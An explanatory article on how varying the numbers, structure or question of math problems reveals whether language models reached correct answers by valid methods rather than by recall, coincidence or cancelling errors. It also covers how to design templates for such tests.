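# Varying a problem to test whether a correct answer came from a valid method

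## How a wrong method can produce a right answer

Testers can vary a problem to find out how a solver reached a correct answer. They change the problem's numbers, its structure or the quantity it asks for, then pose it again and see what happens to the answer. Most recent work applies this technique to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using problems from school and competition mathematics. The best models now score close to full marks on the standard tests in these areas.

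### What a benchmark score records

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare models. They usually mark only the final answer, using a program that extracts the number or formula at the end of a model's solution and checks it against the key. This takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, object that it ignores the reasoning behind the answer, so models sometimes get full credit for right answers that rest on spurious inferences.

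GSM8K is the easiest benchmark in this literature. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced its 8,500 grade-school word problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Every final answer in MATH appears in a box so that a program can mark it by exact match. Researchers often use 500 of these problems, a subset called MATH-500.

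Many MATH problems come from American school contests. The Mathematical Association of America runs the AMC 10 and AMC 12, each with 25 multiple-choice questions in 75 minutes. The AMC 12 covers the whole high-school curriculum except calculus. Students who do well there can go on to its American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 much harder questions in three hours. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which suits automatic marking. AI researchers also use these contests directly as small test sets. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses 40 problems from the 2023 AMC 12 and 30 from each year's AIME.

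A model normally writes out some working, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. A marker can check this working line by line, like a student's solution. But the chain is itself text that the model generates, and the model may have computed the answer differently. It can therefore write a neat chain that it didn't use to get the answer, or reach the right answer despite errors in the chain.

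### Valid methods and the ways around them

Suppose three bags of flour weigh 1.5 kg each, and the problem is to find their total weight. An instance of a problem is one version of it with particular numbers, and a method is valid if its steps justify its answer on every instance. Multiplying the number of bags by the weight of one bag is valid. It gives 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 kg here, and it would also work for seven bags of 2 kg each.

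There are three main routes to 4.5 kg that skip the valid method:

- Recall produces an answer or solution stored from training instead of deriving it. The solver has seen "3 × 1.5 = 4.5" before and repeats the 4.5.
- In a coincidence, a wrong rule gives the right answer because of the particular numbers or case. Adding instead of multiplying also yields 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.
- Cancelling errors are two or more mistakes whose effects on the final answer offset each other. A solver who writes 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.5 and then 3.5 + 1.5 = 4.5 has gone half a kilo too high and then half a kilo too low.

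A program that checks only the final answer gives all of these full marks. A human reader can often see that something went wrong, but it is harder to tell which route the solver took. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2024 AIME. Alice picks a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite nonempty set of positive integers whose largest element is in A. Bob's list has 2024 sets, and the problem is to find the sum of the elements of A. Each element a accounts for 2^(a−1) sets on the list, so the solver has to write 2024 as a sum of distinct powers of two: 8 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 + 1024. So A is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, and its elements sum to 55.

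Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used the wrong count, 2^(a−1) − 1. It tried the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, found none that fitted, then chose {1, …, 10} anyway and added up its elements to get 55. That is the correct answer, although the set is also wrong. Ding and colleagues attribute this to a guess. It could well be luck, since 1 + 2 + … + 10 happens to be 55. But *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports strong signs that training data for the Qwen2.5 models contained AIME 2024 problems, so the model may instead have recalled the answer. The written solution does not show which happened.

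Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning are common, at least in the models of that period. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check solutions with correct answers from three other models, and it found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them.

### Six types of unsound solution

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) has the most detailed sorting of solutions that reach a right answer by a wrong method. Mang, Chen and colleagues studied a version of Qwen3-4B, a small four-billion-parameter model, that they had trained further by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so a correct answer reached by luck earned as much as one reached by sound reasoning.

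The team had the model solve each of 170 questions four times (30 from AIME 2024, 40 from AMC 2023, 50 from MATH-500 and 50 from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of types of false positive, the paper's term for a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. Four PhD students then checked the solutions by hand, sorted the false positives into these types and described any that did not fit, and the team used their work to revise the list. The final counts add up to 131.

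| Type | Count | The paper's small example | Nearest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x ≠ 0; the true solution is x = 2, so no harm follows | Coincidence |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Strikes out the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | Coincidence |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes that it always is | None neatly |
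| Miracle steps | 21 | After some confusing steps, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | Recall (suspected) |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes a triangle is equilateral; the largest-area case happens to be equilateral | Coincidence |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | Cancelling errors in part |

The routes in the last column are not Mang and colleagues' categories, and some examples fit them better than others. Striking out digits is the clearest case of coincidence, since the rule also works for 19/95 but fails on nearly every other fraction. Not checking x and assuming without proof that the best triangle is equilateral are milder errors. Most of the method is right in both cases, and it fails only on a problem where x can be zero or where the best triangle has another shape.

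Inductive overgeneralization is an awkward case because the conclusion in the example is true for every n, so the solver has a correct rule but no adequate reason to believe it.

Outcome irrelevance covers more than one kind of case. In the example, the absolute value removes a single error. But the instructions that Mang and colleagues wrote for their automatic marker also put offsetting errors under this heading, such as two miscalculated numbers that add up to the correct value. Mang and colleagues do not report how many of the 15 are of each kind. The category is also not clearly separate from numerical coincidence. In one example of numerical coincidence, a question asks for the sum of a probability's numerator and denominator, and a solver finds 9/20 instead of 7/22. Both give 29. The numerator is two too high and the denominator two too low, so this could also be called a case of offsetting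 errors.

In a longer example from the paper, careful-looking work reaches the right answer by coincidence. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model undid the operations in the right order but counted each operation as a whole application, so its six reversals took the point back only two applications. Its answer of (−7, −1) is still correct because two applications of the process return any point to where it was, a fact that does not appear in the solution.

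### Where miracle steps come from

A miracle step is puzzling in a different way, because nothing in the working indicates where the correct expression came from. In one case the paper describes, the model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, then writes the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

To look for a source, Mang and colleagues had the model give only a final answer, without any working. They used beam search, a procedure that follows the most probable outputs in parallel, to collect its 64 top candidates for each problem. Across the four benchmarks, the correct answer was among these candidates for 33% to 73% of problems. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for those with other types of unsound solution.

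Mang and colleagues infer that the model recalls answers mostly by ruling out the alternatives. The problems are too hard to solve at a glance, because on competition-level sets the model gets fewer than 20% right in a single attempt even with full working. Blind guessing would do far worse than the probe did, since 64 different guesses among the thousand possible AIME answers would include the right one about 6% of the time. Estimating roughly from cues in the question should work much less well on OlympiadBench, where an answer can be a formula, an interval or a function, but the hit rates there were comparable. Memory is therefore a likely contributor. On this account, the model saw questions with their answers during training, kept the answers without the derivations, and falls back on them when a solution starts to fail.

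There is independent evidence that models of this family were trained on the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given only the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. For Qwen3-4B itself, *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contamination score of 45.9% on MATH, compared with about 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B.

Even so, the probe is weak evidence of recall, and Mang and colleagues describe the link as correlational. The candidates for a problem whose answer is 809 include 807, 808 and 810, which look as much like near misses as like a memory. The 63% rate for the other types also means that the probe usually found the answer even when no miracle step occurred. And models can do some arithmetic without writing it down. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B, answering directly, solved 69%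 of randomly generated two-step problems, which it is unlikely to have memorised. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), models without written reasoning still gave the old answer about 30% of the time after the numbers had changed, and the paper concludes that they mostly recompute. Recall probably explains a good share of miracle steps, but a hit in the answer-only probe cannot establish it for any one problem.

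### Stronger models

Qwen3-4B is small, and its behavior might not carry over to better models. Mang and colleagues therefore built a challenge set of 32 questions. Qwen3-4B had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but every correct answer had come from an unsound solution. Four leading models of the time then answered each question once, and human annotators reviewed the solutions. The share of unsound solutions was 4 of 29 for GPT-5-thinking (13.8%), 8 of 27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro (29.6%), 11 of 26 for Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking (42.3%) and 12 of 25 for o4-mini (48%).

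These rates can't be applied to ordinary problems, because the team selected the set to provoke this kind of error. The models also date from 2025, and several generations have followed. The figure for o4-mini may be too high even for this set, since the model tended to leave out steps and the annotators could not always tell whether its reasoning was valid. Many of the faults were gaps in the argument rather than wild leaps. On one question about a triangular array of numbers, Gemini and Claude treated the sequence as periodic, without proof, because a value in row 21 matched the one in row 1. On another, GPT-5 simplified an expression without considering that a denominator might be zero.

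Newer models still have this problem. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a false step in 24 of 154 correctly answered solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to hard physics questions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined eleven models on difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry. They classed between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (the much older GPT-4.1) of each model's correct answers as invalid shortcuts, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 23.7%. Shortcuts were far more common on harder problems, making up 2.2% of all solutions on easy textbook problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions.

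However, Ren and colleagues define shortcuts more broadly than unsound methods, which raises their estimate. For example, they count finding six consecutive primes with a given product by searching near its sixth root, even though multiplying the primes together proves the answer. Their automatic judges also missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts confirmed, which lowers the estimate.

### Why changing the problem helps

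Reading solutions this closely takes experts a lot of time and can still leave the origin of a number like 1003 in doubt. Changing the problem makes it possible to test the method by checking only the new answer, because a valid method still works while the other routes tend to fail in different ways. With four bags of flour instead of three, multiplication gives the correct 6 kg, addition gives 5.5, a stored answer is still 4.5, and two slips would cancel out again only by chance.

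Only some changes to the problem would reveal the error. If the moving point had gone through four applications instead of six, the model's faulty count would have led to (−7, 3), when the right answer is still (−7, −1). With nine applications, the faulty count and the valid method both give (7, 3), so the error would have gone unnoticed.

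## Working out in advance which change exposes which fault

In the moving-point problem, the model's faulty count leads to the right starting point exactly when the number of applications is a multiple of three. A tester who can write down the suspected method can work this out before testing a model.

### Agreement sets

The original problem is the published one, and a variant is any altered version of it. The answer function, f, computes the correct answer from the problem's constants. A wrong method computes its answer from the same constants using a different function, m. The method's agreement set is the set of instances where m and f give the same result. The original problem must be in this set, or the method would have given a wrong answer and ordinary marking would have caught it. A variant exposes the method only if it lies outside the set.

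In the flour problem, the correct method f multiplies the number of bags by the weight of one bag, and the faulty method m adds the two numbers. Both give the same answer for three bags of 1.5 kg, two bags of 2 kg and five bags of 1.25 kg. For any number of bags n from two upwards, they agree at only one weight, n/(n − 1) kg, which is different for each n. If the original numbers give the same answer under both methods, changing either number alone will therefore always expose the adding.

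Writing a method as a function assumes that the solver would use the same method on every instance. A language model might instead recall the answer to a well-known problem and then work out the variants properly. Right answers on the variants would then show that it has a valid method, but not that it used this method on the original.

### Two cyclists and four faulty solvers

The first question on both the 2023 AMC 10A and AMC 12A appears, with solutions, on Art of Problem Solving's page *2023 AMC 12A Problems/Problem 1*. Cities A and B are 45 miles apart. Alicia cycles from A towards B at 18 miles per hour, and Beth leaves B for A at the same time at 12 miles per hour. How many miles from A do they meet? The gap closes at 30 miles per hour, so they meet after 1.5 hours, when Alicia has ridden 18 × 1.5 = 27 miles. For a distance D and speeds u (Alicia) and v (Beth), the answer function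 is f = Du/(u + v).

Suppose four solvers all answer 27 for bad reasons. This is a worked example, not a finding from the literature.

- Recall: the solver has stored 27 and repeats it, so m = 27.
- Subtraction: the solver takes Alicia's speed from the distance, 45 − 18 = 27, so m = D − u. Subtracting miles per hour from miles makes no sense, but the number is right.
- Remembered time: the solver has stored the fact that the riders meet after 1.5 hours and multiplies Alicia's speed by it, so m = 1.5u.
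- Double swap: the solver mixes up the riders' speeds and so places the meeting 18 miles from A. It then mixes up the cities too and gives the distance from B, 45 − 18 = 27. Here m = D − Dv/(u + v), which equals Du/(u + v) whatever the constants are.

| Variant | Correct answer | Recall | Subtraction | Remembered time | Double swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (45 miles, 18 and 12 mph) | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
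| Speeds 20 and 10 | 30 | 27 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Speeds 18 and 9 | 30 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 30 |
| Distance 60 | 36 | 27 | 42 | 27 | 36 |
| Alicia starts half an hour early | 30.6 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 23.4 |

The changes to the speeds and the distance are renumberings, which alter the constants but not the valid method. No renumbering can expose the double swap, because the double swap gives the same answer as the valid method on every instance.

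The head start is a structural change, a small edit after which the original solution no longer applies. Alicia first rides 9 miles alone. The two riders then cover the remaining 36 miles between them in 1.2 hours. Alicia rides another 21.6 miles in that time, so they meet 30.6 miles from A. The double-swap solver uses 12 miles per hour as Alicia's speed, calculates that they meet 21.6 miles from A, and then gives the distance from B, 23.4 miles. Its two mistakes no longer cancel because only Alicia gets a head start.

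The other three answers in the last row assume that these solvers overlook the head start. A solver using the remembered time might instead add the extra half hour to it and answer 18 × 2 = 36. A tester can calculate exactly what a wrong formula gives for new constants, but has to guess how a faulty solver will treat new information.

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) turned this problem into a template, which replaces some constants with variables and specifies the values they may take. Alicia's speed varies between 10 and 20 miles per hour, Beth's is always 30 minus Alicia's, and the distance stays at 45 miles. The riders therefore always meet after 1.5 hours, and a solver that has memorized that time gets every instance right. The template does catch recall and subtraction, which both work only when Alicia rides at 18 miles per hour. The two speeds probably have a fixed sum to keep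 the answers whole numbers.

A model could plausibly pick up the 1.5 from its training data, since several written solutions on the Art of Problem Solving page work out the meeting time. Another solution there uses Alicia's share of the combined speed, which is three-fifths. A solver that had stored this fraction would show the opposite pattern, getting the 60-mile variant right (0.6 × 60 = 36) but failing on the template whenever Alicia's speed was not 18. The quantities a template holds fixed determine which stored results it can detect.

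In some of Yao and colleagues' other templates, the answer never changes, so a solver can get full marks by recalling the original answer. One problem asks for the acute angle between two lines, and the template pairs the slopes so that the angle is always 45 degrees. In another, a frog makes random jumps along the number line, and the chance that it lands on the number the template picks is always 1/2.

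Changing more constants at once can make a test worse. Changing the speeds to 20 and 10 exposes subtraction, and so does changing the distance to 60 miles, but making both changes does not, because the correct answer is then 60 × 20/30 = 40, and 60 − 20 is also 40. In general, subtraction gives the correct answer when v = u²/(D − u). For a distance of 45 miles, only seven pairs of whole-number speeds satisfy this equation, and only two of them (18 and 12, 20 and 16) are realistic for cyclists.

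### Reading the wrong answers

Speeds of 18 and 9 expose three of the solvers, but all three answer 27, so the tester learns only that something is wrong. A ride of 60 miles at speeds of 16 and 8 is more informative. The correct answer is 40, but a solver who recalls the answer gives 27, one who subtracts gives 44, and one who uses the remembered time gives 24. A wrong answer then indicates which of the three methods the solver used, provided the tester has thought of the right candidates.

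Education researchers have long diagnosed pupils this way. Brown and Van Lehn call a child's errors systematic if some procedure produces the child's wrong answers. They describe how researchers used two computer systems, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, to analyse the work of thousands of students and catalogue faulty subtraction procedures. For example, a child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column answers 45 to 52 − 17 (the correct answer is 35) and 43 to 61 − 24 (the correct answer is 37). This procedure's agreement set consists of the subtractions that need no borrowing, so a worksheet with only those would never reveal the fault.

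Wrong answers from language models can be informative too, though they are harder to interpret. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of having a model solve problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates based on GSM8K. One used written reasoning and the other two used program code. On one problem, all three gave about 162 on every instance, when the correct answer was 342. The paper attributes this to the model misunderstanding the problem before it calculated anything. A shared misreading is more likely than three sets of matching calculation errors, but ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key could produce the same pattern. On another problem, about the hours someone spends writing letters each week, one of the code-based methods answered 6 instead of 3 on all eight instances of the original version. An answer exactly double the correct one suggests that the program counted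 something twice.

There are often too many possible wrong methods to list by hand. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, faced this problem with a system that turns questions about a table into formal queries. For each question, the system found many queries that returned the correct answer, and most of the difficulty was in removing the spurious ones, which did not match the question's meaning. Pasupat and Liang generated fictitious tables, had crowd workers answer the questions on them, and used these answers to filter the queries. This ruled out 92.1% of the spurious queries.

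### How often a wrong rule works

A tester with no particular wrong method in mind can still ask how large agreement sets (the problems on which a wrong method gives the right answer) tend to be. For the false cancellation 16/64 = 1/4, there are few enough two-digit fractions to check every case. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells a story about the lecturer Haim Shapira, who arrived at 16/64 in a probability course for engineers and reduced it to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. No student commented for more than a minute and a half.

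The fraction has the pattern ab/bc, where a, b and c are digits from 1 to 9, and striking out b leaves a/c. The result is correct when (10a + b)c = a(10b + c). Of the 729 possible combinations, nine have three equal digits, such as 33/33, and work trivially. Of the other 720, only four work: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A tester who picked one of the 720 at random would find that the rule fails 99.4% of the time.

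A tester who chose fractions that look like the original might do much worse. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, prove that a cancellation of this kind still works when the fraction is extended with more copies of the repeated digit. Thus 166/664 and 1666/6664 also equal 1/4, and striking out a 6 from the top and bottom of either still gives the right answer.

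When the rules are polynomials, which are expressions that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often coincidences occur. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats, so x²y³ has degree 5. Suppose f and m are different polynomials of degree at most d, and a tester draws each constant independently and uniformly at random from a finite set S of numbers. Then f and m agree with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S.

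Cook (2026), in *Spot checking polynomial identities*, compares two polynomials f and m by applying the lemma to their difference, f − m, since the lemma concerns how often a nonzero polynomial equals zero. If f and m differ, the chance that they agree on all k independent draws is at most (d/|S|)^k. The reason is easiest to see with a single variable, where a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros.

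To find when subtraction gives the correct answer to the cyclists' problem, we set the two answers equal and multiply both sides by u + v to remove the division. The result is Dv − uv − u² = 0, which has degree 2. If a tester drew the distance and both speeds independently from the whole numbers 1 to 50, subtraction would therefore be right at most 2/50 = 4% of the time, and right on two such draws at most 0.16% of the time. The same limits hold for recall and the remembered time, whose equations also have degree 2. They don't hold for the double swap, because its m is the same function as f and the lemma requires two different functions.

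### Where the bound fails

The published cyclist template breaks the condition that values be drawn independently, because Beth's speed depends on Alicia's. The remembered time is wrong for nearly all combinations of distance and speeds, but the template samples only from the few for which that time is right.

The bound is also weak when the range is narrow. The equation for striking out digits has degree 2 and there are nine digits to draw from, so the lemma guarantees only that the rule works at most 2/9 (22%) of the time. The true figure, including the nine trivial cases, is 13 in 729, or 1.8%. If S has no more elements than the degree, the bound is 100% or higher and gives no information. For example, n³ − 6n² + 12n − 6 equals n when n is 1, 2 or 3, but 10 when n is 4, so testing it only on 1 to 3 would never show that it differs from n.

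A wider range doesn't necessarily help with rules that treat cases differently, because these are not polynomials. Software engineers have studied this problem for decades as coincidental correctness, which occurs when a program runs its faulty part and still produces the correct output. In *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, Lipton (2009) recalls that he and Richard DeMillo published a version of the lemma in 1978 for people who tested programs.

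Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, give the example of a program that should return the middle of three numbers x, y and z. When y is the lowest and z is the highest, the program should return x, but a faulty line returns y. With the inputs 3, 3 and 5 it still correctly returns 3, because x and y are equal. With 2, 1 and 3 it returns 1 instead of 2.

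The agreement set of this faulty program is very large. Three different numbers can come in six orders, and only one of these triggers the wrong answer, so the program is right five times out of six, whether the numbers go up to ten or to a million. Yao and colleagues use at most five variants per problem, and five random tests would all miss the fault 40% of the time. Similarly, the faulty count in the moving-point problem gives the right answer for a third of all whole numbers, however far they range.

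For a test to fail, the program has to reach the fault, the fault has to make some internal value wrong, and the wrong value has to affect the output. With the inputs 3, 3 and 5, the program reaches the fault but no value becomes wrong. In other tests, a value becomes wrong but a later step keeps it from affecting the output. In an earlier study that Abou Assi and colleagues summarise, this happened in 15.7% of 19,873 tests on small programs with artificial faults. In Defects4J, a collection of 395 real faults in Java software, Abou Assi and colleagues found about 38 times as many such tests as failing tests.

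These tests also executed more conditional statements, remainders, multiplications and divisions than failing tests did. Some of these operations lose information. For instance, if a program takes the remainder on division by 3, a wrong 4 gives the same result as a correct 1. Contest problems often end with a step that loses information too, such as adding a fraction's numerator and denominator, which gives 29 for both 9/20 and 7/22.

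Rounding also loses information. One problem in VAR-MATH asks how many positive perfect squares less than 2023 are divisible by 5. The squares are those of 1 to 44, so the answer is 44/5 rounded down, which is 8. If a solver miscalculates 44² as more than 2023 and stops at 43, rounding 43/5 down still gives 8. The template allows 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 as divisors, and only 11 exposes this mistake, because only 11 divides 44.

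The same template shows how a restriction on the constants can hide a missing case. The solver might believe that a square is divisible by a number only if its root is. This is true for all five divisors because they are prime, but it is false for 9, which divides 3² but not 3. With 9 as the divisor, the solver would answer 4 instead of the correct 14.

### Matching the change to the fault

The last kind of change, a changed question, keeps the situation but asks for a different quantity. A tester could ask how long the cyclists ride before they meet. The remembered-time solver already remembers the answer, 1.5 hours, and the double-swap solver also gets it right because swapping the speeds does not change their sum. Asking how many miles Alicia rides in the first hour exposes the double-swap solver, which answers 12 instead of 18. This question doesn't involve either city, so the solver's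 second mistake cannot undo the first.

The table below generalises from the worked examples. It includes a solver that has memorised the whole formula Du/(u + v) without understanding why it works. Changing the numbers cannot expose this solver, but on the head-start variant it would answer 27 if it applied the formula unchanged.

| Route to the right answer | Renumbering | Structural change | Changed question |
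|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the final answer | Exposes it if the correct answer changes; the old answer then tends to reappear | Exposes it if the correct answer changes | Exposes it if the new quantity has a different value |
| Recall of an intermediate result | Exposes it only if that result changes | Exposes it if the edit makes the stored result wrong or insufficient | Can miss it, especially if the stored result is the new answer |
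| Recall of the solution method | Does not expose it | Exposes it if the solver applies the old steps unchanged | Exposes it if the solver cannot adapt the steps |
| Coincidence | Exposes it outside the agreement set; the wrong answer can identify the rule | Often exposes it, but the wrong answer may look like recall | Hard to predict, since the rule may not apply to the new quantity |
| Errors that cancel only for certain numbers | Usually exposes them | Usually exposes them | Exposes them if the new quantity depends on only one of the errors |
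| Errors that cancel for all numbers | Does not expose them | Exposes them if the edit upsets the balance between the errors | Exposes them if the new quantity depends on only one of the errors |

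## Building a template and choosing the instances

Writing each variant and working out its correct answer by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers usually write one template per problem and have a program produce the instances.

### Three functions for one problem

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava et al., 2024) rewrites 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH as short programs, a collection called Functional MATH. Each program has three functions. `inputs` draws new constants from the allowed values, `problem` puts them into the question, and `solution`, the answer function, computes the correct answer from them.

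One of the original problems is to find the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are put in random order. The E's are equally likely to land in any of the 21 pairs of places, and six of those pairs are adjacent, so the E's are together with probability 6/21 = 2/7 and apart with probability 5/7. In a word of n letters with two E's, n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of places are adjacent, so the E's are together with probability 2/n and apart with probability (n − 2)/n.

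In the template, `inputs` picks a length n from 6 to 16, a position for the double E, and random capital letters other than E for the other places. `solution` divides n − 2 by n and cancels any common factor, so a nine-letter string gives 7/9. The random letters can repeat, which changes the number of distinct arrangements but not the answer, since that depends only on the positions of the E's.

A solver who has memorized the answer 5/7 is right only when n is 7. If the eleven lengths are equally likely, that happens 9.1% of the time.

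Srivastava and colleagues made three instances of each problem, one each for October, November and December 2023. They published these instances but kept the programs private, which makes future instances less likely to end up in training data. A model that always gave a stored answer of 5/7 would get all three instances of the SIXTEEN problem right only once in 1,331 tries, but it would get at least one right 25% of the time. GPT-4, which had solved the original, got one of the three right, so its result is little evidence that it had a method.

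The template can't expose a solver who has memorised (n − 2)/n without knowing why it holds, because the number of E's never changes. Adding a third E would expose such a solver. With seven letters, the probability that no two of the three E's touch is 2/7, but the memorised formula still gives 5/7. The random strings also make counting letters a larger part of the task than it was in the original. Language models process text in chunks that often cover several letters, so a model could use a valid method and still miscount a string of 16 letters.

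### Four steps from a contest problem to a template

For VAR-MATH, Yao and colleagues turned AMC and AIME problems into templates in four steps:

1. Structural analysis: work out how the answer depends on the constants in the problem.
2. Parameters: choose which constants to vary and over what values. Constants that define the problem, such as π, stay as they are.
3. Answer formula: derive the answer in terms of the variables and verify it by hand. It can be an expression, a list that pairs each input with its answer, or a single constant.
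4. Precision: decide how to round the variables and the answer, so that a correct solution does not fail on a decimal place.

A lottery problem from the 2024 AIME shows what the first three involve. Jen picks four different numbers from 1 to 10, and the lottery then draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers come up and the grand prize if all four do. The solver must find the probability that she won the grand prize given that she won a prize, write it as a fraction in lowest terms, and add the numerator and denominator.

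Suppose there are N numbers instead of 10. All four of Jen's numbers can come up in one way, exactly three in 4(N − 4) ways, and exactly two in 3(N − 4)(N − 5) ways. These add up to (3N − 11)(N − 4) + 1. The probability is 1 divided by this total, and the answer is the sum of its numerator and denominator, so the answer function is (3N − 11)(N − 4) + 2. It gives 116 for the original ten numbers. Yao and colleagues vary N from 10 to 20.

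The formula is right, but the template's wording in the paper is wrong because it describes the numbers as {1, 2, 3, …, 9, N}. If N is 15, that set contains only the numbers 1 to 9 and 15, so the correct answer to the question as written is still 116, while the formula gives 376. A careful reader could be marked wrong, while a solver who skims the list and assumes it runs up to 15 would be marked right. Writing "the whole numbers from 1 to N" would avoid the problem. Checking the formula alone would never catch this kind of mistake.

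Some problems cannot be varied, for example because they are already in general form, with letters instead of numbers, or because they work for only one set of constants. Yao and colleagues could make templates for 86 of their 100 problems. They seem to have kept at least some of the others unchanged, since their version of the 2024 AIME contains 126 questions, and its 24 templates, with at most five variants each, account for at most 120. In Functional MATH, GPT-4 got 541 problems right in every version, but Srivastava and colleagues had been unable to vary 239 of them, so almost half of its passes are no evidence of how it would handle new numbers.

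### Conditions on the constants

The original constants usually meet unstated conditions, which the tester has to find before choosing new ones. One AMC problem has positive numbers x and y with y³ = x² and (y − x)² = 4y², and asks for x + y. Yao and colleagues replace the 4 with k, so that the answer is (√k + 1)²(√k + 2). They allow only 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, which keeps the answers whole. Positive values below 1 would cause a more serious problem than fractional answers, because the equations would have two positive solutions and the formula would find only one. With k = 1/4, it finds the solution with y = 9/4 and misses the one with y = 1/4.

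Divisibility often matters in word problems. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a GSM-Symbolic template about someone who peels shrimps and then sautés them in batches. The total must be a multiple of the batch size. With 100 shrimps and batches of 30, the formula would give three and a third batches, but the cook would need four. The valid method would then include rounding up, so the instance would differ from the original in more than its numbers.

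Sometimes the constants have to be changed together. Another AMC problem is to find the number of digits in 8⁵ × 5¹⁰ × 15⁵. The product factors into fifteen 2s, fifteen 5s and five 3s. The 2s and 5s pair up to make 10¹⁵, which leaves 3⁵ = 243, so the number has 18 digits. If the exponents varied freely, some 2s or 5s would be left over and the method would need an extra calculation. Yao and colleagues therefore vary the exponents of 8 and 15 and compute the exponent of 5 from them, so that the 2s and 5s still pair up.

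Tying constants together can also give the hardest step of a problem the same answer in every instance, so that a solver who remembers the answer can skip the step. In one question from the 2025 AIME, six points A to F lie on a line in that order and a point G lies off it. The task is to find the area of triangle BGE, given five distances along the line and the lengths CG = 40 and DG = 30. Yao and colleagues vary only the gap between B and C, and adjust three of the given distances to match. The distance from C to D stays at 14, so G is 24 above the line in every instance. Finding that height is the difficult step, and a solver who remembered it would only need to work out the base BE, halve it and multiply by 24.

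The tie is reasonable because most triangles with whole-number sides do not have whole-number heights, but some do. If G were 13 from C and 15 from D, its height would be 12 and the area would fall from 468 to 234. A short list of such triangles would test the missing step.

A template can also lose a special case that made the original hard. One AMC problem defines a function f by a rule about divisors and asks for f(2023). The value of f(n) is the product of 1 − p over the different primes p that divide n. Since 2023 = 7 × 17 × 17, the answer is (−6) × (−16) = 96, and the solver has to count 17 only once. The template's other values are 2019, 2021, 2027 and 2029, none of which has a repeated prime factor. A solver who wrongly counts a repeated prime every time it occurs, but has memorised 96, would get all five right. Adding 2025 = 3⁴ × 5² would catch this error, because the correct answer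 there is 8 and the faulty rule gives 256.

### Keeping the numbers a similar size

If the new numbers are much bigger than the old ones, a solver with a valid method may fail on the arithmetic. Yao and colleagues mostly keep the numbers close to those in the original. For example, one of their templates adds and subtracts cubes, and the largest cube is 18³ in the original and at most 38³ in the variants.

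A Functional MATH template about two spinners can make the arithmetic much harder than in the original problem. One original spinner has four sections labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other has five labelled 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The problem asks for the probability that the product of the two results is a two-digit even number, and no product is larger than 45. In the template, the required number of digits can be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, and the labels grow to match. For ten digits, the solver has to multiply five-digit numbers at least twenty times without a calculator. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their generators sometimes produce unreasonably large numbers, but describe this as rare.

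The same template has a more serious fault. The code chooses four labels for the first spinner and then adds zero to five more, but the text still describes the spinner as having "four equal sections". If each number of extra labels is equally likely, five in six instances are self-contradictory.

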